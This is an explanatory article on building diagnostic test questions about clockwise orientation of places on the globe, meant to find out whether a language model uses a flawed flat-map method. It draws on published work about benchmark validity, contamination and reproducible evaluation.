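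The figure of 19 depends on the assumptions. If the model slips 20% of the time, a right answer counts against the flat-map method by only 4 to 1. An evaluator who has seen a model write out the flat-map method on earlier questions also shouldn't start from even odds. If the evaluator starts at 9 to 1 in favour of that method, one right answer about Perth, counted at 19 to 1, shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 against it.

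A single diagnostic item also separates only the methods that disagree about it. A model that counts longitude from 0 to 360 gets Perth right and fails on Madrid, Rome and Algiers. With three candidates that start out equally likely, the probabilities go like this:

| | Raw longitudes | Longitudes from 0 to 360 | Sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a right answer on San Francisco, Tokyo, Perth | 3% | 49% | 49% |
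| After a right answer on Madrid, Rome, Algiers as well | 5% | 5% | 90% |

So if an evaluator asked only Davis's Perth question and the model answered correctly, the chance that its method was sound would still be no better than even.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

*Construct validity* is how far a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and use a questionnaire instead. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were a bit rough. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement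 averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to start by defining what the test is meant to measure, and the verdict on orientation questions depends on that definition. Davis's twelve questions are a fair sample of "telling clockwise from counterclockwise for well-separated cities in the Americas", but not of "telling clockwise from counterclockwise on the Earth", because they leave out most of the Earth. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with awkward numbers. Nobody chose Davis's cities to suit the shoelace formula, but restricting them to one hemisphere has the same effect.

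Bean and colleagues also advise testing separately for any other skill that a question needs. A model can fail the Perth question because it has the wrong coordinates for Perth, which is a gap in its knowledge of places rather than its understanding of direction. The evaluator can ask for the three sets of coordinates in a separate conversation, or supply them in the question.

The mathematics teacher Craig Barton's rule of thumb for choosing diagnostic questions is that nobody should be able to answer one correctly while still holding the misconception it is meant to detect. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) quote this rule in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*. They studied 20,964 answers from a school mathematics platform and found 343 that were correct but rested on faulty reasoning. For (−8) − (−5), some pupils took 5 from 8 and put a minus sign in front because the question had minus signs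 in it, which gave the correct answer, −3. The same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

Two of the fifteen questions produced 71% of these cases. The difference between questions that a memorised rule can solve, which had seemed more vulnerable, and other questions disappeared when Imran and Bulathwela removed those two. The problem came from the particular numbers in the two questions. An evaluator can therefore fix it with little effort by listing the mistakes people are known to make, working out the answer each would give, and changing the numbers if a mistake gives the right answer.

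### Seven questions

The table applies that remedy to orientation questions. It shows the answer each method predicts for seven sets of places, with the result of the calculation in brackets. The spherical test gives the correct answers.

| Places, in order | Raw longitudes | Longitudes from 0 to 360 | Spherical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago; New York; Atlanta | clockwise (−107) | clockwise (−107) | clockwise (−0.025) |
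| San Francisco; Tokyo; Perth | clockwise, wrong (−17,776) | counterclockwise (+6,570) | counterclockwise (+0.50) |
| Auckland; Seattle; Minneapolis | clockwise (−1,673) | clockwise (−2,620) | clockwise (−0.22) |
| Madrid; Rome; Algiers | clockwise (−69) | counterclockwise, wrong (+1,785) | clockwise (−0.017) |
| 60° N 120° W; 70° N 0°; 60° N 120° E | clockwise, wrong (−2,400) | counterclockwise (+1,200) | counterclockwise (+0.46) |
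| 70° N 120° W; 60° N 0°; 70° N 120° E | counterclockwise (+2,400) | clockwise, wrong (−1,200) | counterclockwise (+0.37) |
| Paris; Irkutsk; Moscow | counterclockwise, wrong (+582) | counterclockwise, wrong (+582) | clockwise (−0.082) |

Chicago, New York and Atlanta test whether the model can do the task at all. Auckland, Seattle and Minneapolis are a control. The route crosses the antimeridian, but every method gets it right, so a model that fails here has some problem other than the flat map. Testing only one route round the pole could mislead, because raw longitudes happen to give the right answer for the one in the sixth row.

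Both flat methods score four out of seven. A model that answers "clockwise" every time gets the same score, and a guesser scores four or more half the time. An evaluator can therefore tell the methods apart only by which questions they get right, not by their totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) similarly argues for publishing results question by question, because a focus on overall scores leaves too little evidence to judge what a benchmark measures.

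Any two of the three columns differ in at least three rows, so if a model slips once, its answers still match its own method's column better than either of the others. If it has a 5% chance of slipping on each question, it would slip at most once in about 96% of tests.

A match between a rule and a model's answers still doesn't prove that the model uses that rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the same approach to a different task, comparing how well several candidate rules, including the correct one, predict a model's answers. The paper warns that the rule that predicts best need not be the model's actual algorithm, and that one model may contain both a rule of thumb and an exact calculation.

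A solver that used the north-south cue ("clockwise" whenever the second place is further north than the third) would answer all seven questions the same way as the flat-map method with raw longitudes. An evaluator who saw that pattern would wrongly conclude that the solver used the flat-map formula.

An evaluator can catch such a coincidence before running the test. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, a guide for psychologists, recommends simulating the results each rival theory would produce in a planned experiment and checking whether they could reveal which theory produced them. For orientation questions, simulating each method takes a few lines of code, and the evaluator should include even methods that seem silly.

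### Asking in every order

An evaluator can rule out this coincidence by asking about each set of three cities in all six orders, each in a new conversation. Starting the same circuit from a different city must not change the answer, and swapping two cities must reverse it.

The north-south cue can't meet the first requirement. The second place would have to be north of the third, the third north of the first and the first north of the second, which is impossible. The only alternative is that none of these is true, which happens only if all three places are at the same latitude. The cue therefore gives inconsistent answers on every row of the table. The flat-map method is consistent across all six orders, even where it is wrong. A model that always answers with the same word gets exactly half the questions right.

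Asking in every order also detects the method of measuring the other two longitudes from the first place, because that method's answer on the fifth row of the table changes with the starting point.

Six orders of seven sets make 42 questions, but these aren't 42 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that has San Francisco's coordinates wrong may fail several of the six questions about it. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests with groups of related questions, the usual error bars were wrong even after the standard correction for grouping. Counting sets of places is safer than counting questions. A guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six orders of one set right.

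### Turning the globe

An evaluator can usefully check any method by changing a detail that should make no difference, as Cohn and Blackwell did with the means of travel. For orientation questions, the natural detail to change is the zero line of longitude. Adding the same number of degrees to all three longitudes rotates the triangle around the Earth's axis without changing its shape or the direction of travel around it.

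Cities can't move, so the evaluator has to drop the names and ask about three points. Chicago, New York and Atlanta have longitudes of −87.63, −74.01 and −84.39. Moved 100 degrees west and written in the usual range, they become 172.37, −174.01 and 175.61. The flat-map method now gives

(−346.38)(−8.13) − (3.24)(−1.17) = 2,816.1 + 3.8 = +2,819.9

which is counterclockwise and wrong. Moving the points 80 degrees east instead puts them at −7.63, 5.99 and −4.39. Raw longitudes now work, and it is counting from 0 to 360 that gives +2,819.9. The determinant is −0.025 in every position.

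This is perhaps the cleanest diagnostic item. It needs no knowledge of geography, the triangle is small enough that great circles hardly matter, and the original version serves as the control. The evaluator has to choose the shift deliberately, because a random one would put the 180° line between these three points less than 4% of the time.

### Questions with no coordinates

A model could pass all the tests so far with a good formula and no understanding of what the formula is for. Davis's two remaining suggestions help detect this. His question about tracing the border of France has three possible answers (clockwise, counterclockwise or self-intersecting), so a guess is less likely to be right than with two. A model that fails may not know the border, which the evaluator can check by asking it to list the places along the way.

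Whether a 6 is drawn clockwise or counterclockwise is a question that needs no facts beyond the digit's shape. A guess would be right half the time, so the question needs variations. If somebody draws the 6 on a shop window from outside, a person inside sees the loop go clockwise. If somebody draws it on paper, turns the sheet upside down and traces the line again from the same end, the figure looks like a 9, but the loop still runs counterclockwise. A model that had only learned the sentence "a 6 is drawn counterclockwise" from handwriting lessons would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

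The drawings test whether the words "clockwise" and "counterclockwise" mean anything to the model apart from the sign of a calculation. The model's answers about them wouldn't show how well it handles the globe.

### Asking where the method fails

The evaluator can also ask the model when the shoelace formula would give the wrong direction for three cities. A correct reply is some evidence of understanding, but the model may be repeating a familiar sentence about the 180° line. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

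A harder test is to ask the model to name three cities for which the flat-map method fails, and three whose route crosses the antimeridian without making it fail. The evaluator can check both answers by calculation. Auckland, Seattle and Minneapolis would be a correct answer to the second part. A model that has learned only the warning about the antimeridian could find such a case only by trying cities at random.

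The evaluator should ask about the seven sets of places first, in their own conversations, because asking about the formula's limits beforehand may remind the model to watch for them. It then makes sense to repeat the seven sets after the question about limits. If a model fails the Perth question the first time but passes it after the reminder, it had knowledge that it didn't use. If it fails both times, it may not have had that knowledge.

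An evaluator with too many explanations to read could have another model grade them. Imran and Bulathwela tried this on pupils' answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of the cases in which faulty reasoning had led to a correct answer. But because such cases made up only 1.6% of answers, it raised about four false alarms for every real one. They suggest asking the pupil a follow-up question instead, and a diagnostic item serves the same purpose for a model.

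### Repeated runs, with and without tools

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each piece of text partly at random. Setting the "temperature", which controls that randomness, to zero doesn't fully remove the variation. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran questions about compass directions up to 90 times each and found no combination of settings that made every model give the same answers each time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 83.3% through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a gap too large to put down to chance.

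They found that with the temperature at zero and a fixed starting point for the random numbers, three runs were usually enough to get a stable average. But their tests had 100 and 5,760 questions, enough for changes in individual answers to largely cancel out. With seven sets of places, these changes cancel out much less, so ten or twenty runs of each question would be more sensible. Ten right answers about Perth are good evidence that the model answers that question reliably, but they don't count as ten diagnostic items, because a model that had memorised the answer would also get it right ten times.

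Blackwell and colleagues also advise recording the exact version of the model, the service, the settings, the number of runs and the date. Davis described o1-preview's method in only one sentence and a parenthetical note. That is normal for an informal test, but it means nobody can now check how consistent the method was.

The evaluator should run the questions both with and without tools and report the results separately, because a model without tools has to choose a method and carry it out, while a model with Python mainly has to choose one and can leave the arithmetic to the computer. Running code also leaves a better record of the method than written working does. If a model's program subtracts raw longitudes and its answer follows the program's output, there is little doubt that this method produced the answer.

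### Wording and the answer key

A model that answers "clockwise" about Perth may be answering as if the places were on a wall map, which Davis and Aaronson's prompt allows. The evaluator can rule out that reading by stating in the question that the shortest path joins each pair of places, and that the direction is the one seen from above, going around the smaller of the two regions these paths create.

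The phrase "shortest path" in the explicit wording hints that the Pacific matters, so a right answer may be partly due to the hint. The plain wording avoids the hint, but a model may get it wrong because it read the question differently. An evaluator can address both problems by running both versions. If a model is right only with the explicit wording, it can handle a globe when told to, and the evaluator has learned something about its defaults.

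The answer key should come from software that the evaluator didn't write. GeographicLib's *Online geodesic polygon calculations using the Planimeter utility* describes a free tool, Planimeter, that takes a list of coordinates, joins them by shortest paths on an accurate model of the slightly flattened Earth, and returns the area inside. The area is positive if the route runs counterclockwise. According to the GeographicLib manual, Planimeter measures the smaller region by default and accepts routes around a pole, so its sign follows the convention above.

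Planimeter can also join the points by lines of constant compass heading. That would reverse the answer for Paris, Irkutsk and Moscow, because such a line from Paris to Irkutsk passes south of Moscow. The question about those cities is fair only if it specifies which kind of line to use. Otherwise, the evaluator should drop it or accept both answers.

Even careful authors make mistakes in answer keys. In September 2024, more than a year after their test, Davis and Aaronson noticed that they had misworded two of the numerical problems and miscalculated the answer to one of them. They had already dropped another problem after running it, because they found that mathematicians don't know the answer. None of this affected the orientation questions. Publishing an answer key with its working, as they did, makes such mistakes possible to find.

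### Questions that models may have seen

Davis's Perth question is online, like the twelve city questions, and has been since October 2024. He didn't print the answer, but he wrote that the model's method would get it wrong, so anyone who knows the method can work out the answer. A model trained since then could have learned that the method fails for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth. A right answer from a model of late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than one from o1-preview would have been.

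Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and checking whether the public ones have leaked into training data. This is easy with orientation questions because a program can pick three towns at random, apply all the candidate methods and keep the sets where the methods disagree, excluding any whose towns are nearly in line. It could produce thousands of new questions in a second, and the evaluator can publish the program while keeping the questions secret. If a model gets San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth right but does badly on new routes across the Pacific, it probably memorized the published example.

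The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance about running benchmarks, and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

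### What an evaluator may report

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise that evidence supports particular claims, and that stronger claims need more of it. "Does the model understand clockwise order?" is then too blunt a question to answer with yes or no. An evaluator can choose from a range of statements and report the strongest one that the evidence supports:

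| Statement | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The model answered these questions correctly. | The questions, the answers, the model's version, the settings and the date |
| It does better than guessing on questions like these. | Enough right answers to exclude luck, with "clockwise" correct about half the time |
| It has a general procedure for this region. | Right answers about unpublished sets of towns, consistent in all six orders |
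| It gives right answers anywhere on Earth. | Right answers to new diagnostic items of every kind: across the Pacific, across Greenwich, round a pole and, with the lines specified, nearly in line |
| It knows where its method applies. | Reliable use of the flat formula where it works and of something else where it doesn't, plus its own correct examples of both |
| It understands clockwise order. | All of the above, right answers about borders and drawings, and a statement of what the evaluator means by "understands" |

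The fifth statement doesn't suit a model that applies the spherical test to every question, because such a model never has to switch methods. The evaluator would instead have to ask it why the test works and what it would do with three towns on the equator.

The table leaves out "The model uses the flat-map method" because that claim is about how the model works and might be true of models at several of these levels. Supporting it requires wrong answers where the method fails, right answers on controls such as Auckland, and the same pattern over repeated runs. The case would be much stronger with code that the model ran, or if editing the model's working changed its answer.

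One wrong answer about Perth might come from a bad coordinate, an arithmetic mistake or reliance on a flat map. To report that a model can't tell clockwise from counterclockwise across the Pacific, an evaluator needs wrong answers on several such routes, with the coordinates supplied and the convention for clockwise explained.

None of the statements settles whether to rely on the model for a particular job. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that even a well-supported claim about an ability doesn't show that a test result will hold in practice. A company that wants a model to check the direction of property boundaries in Ohio needs only the third statement. A company that draws shipping zones around Fiji needs the fourth, and should also test the model on its own zones, since those have many more than three corners.
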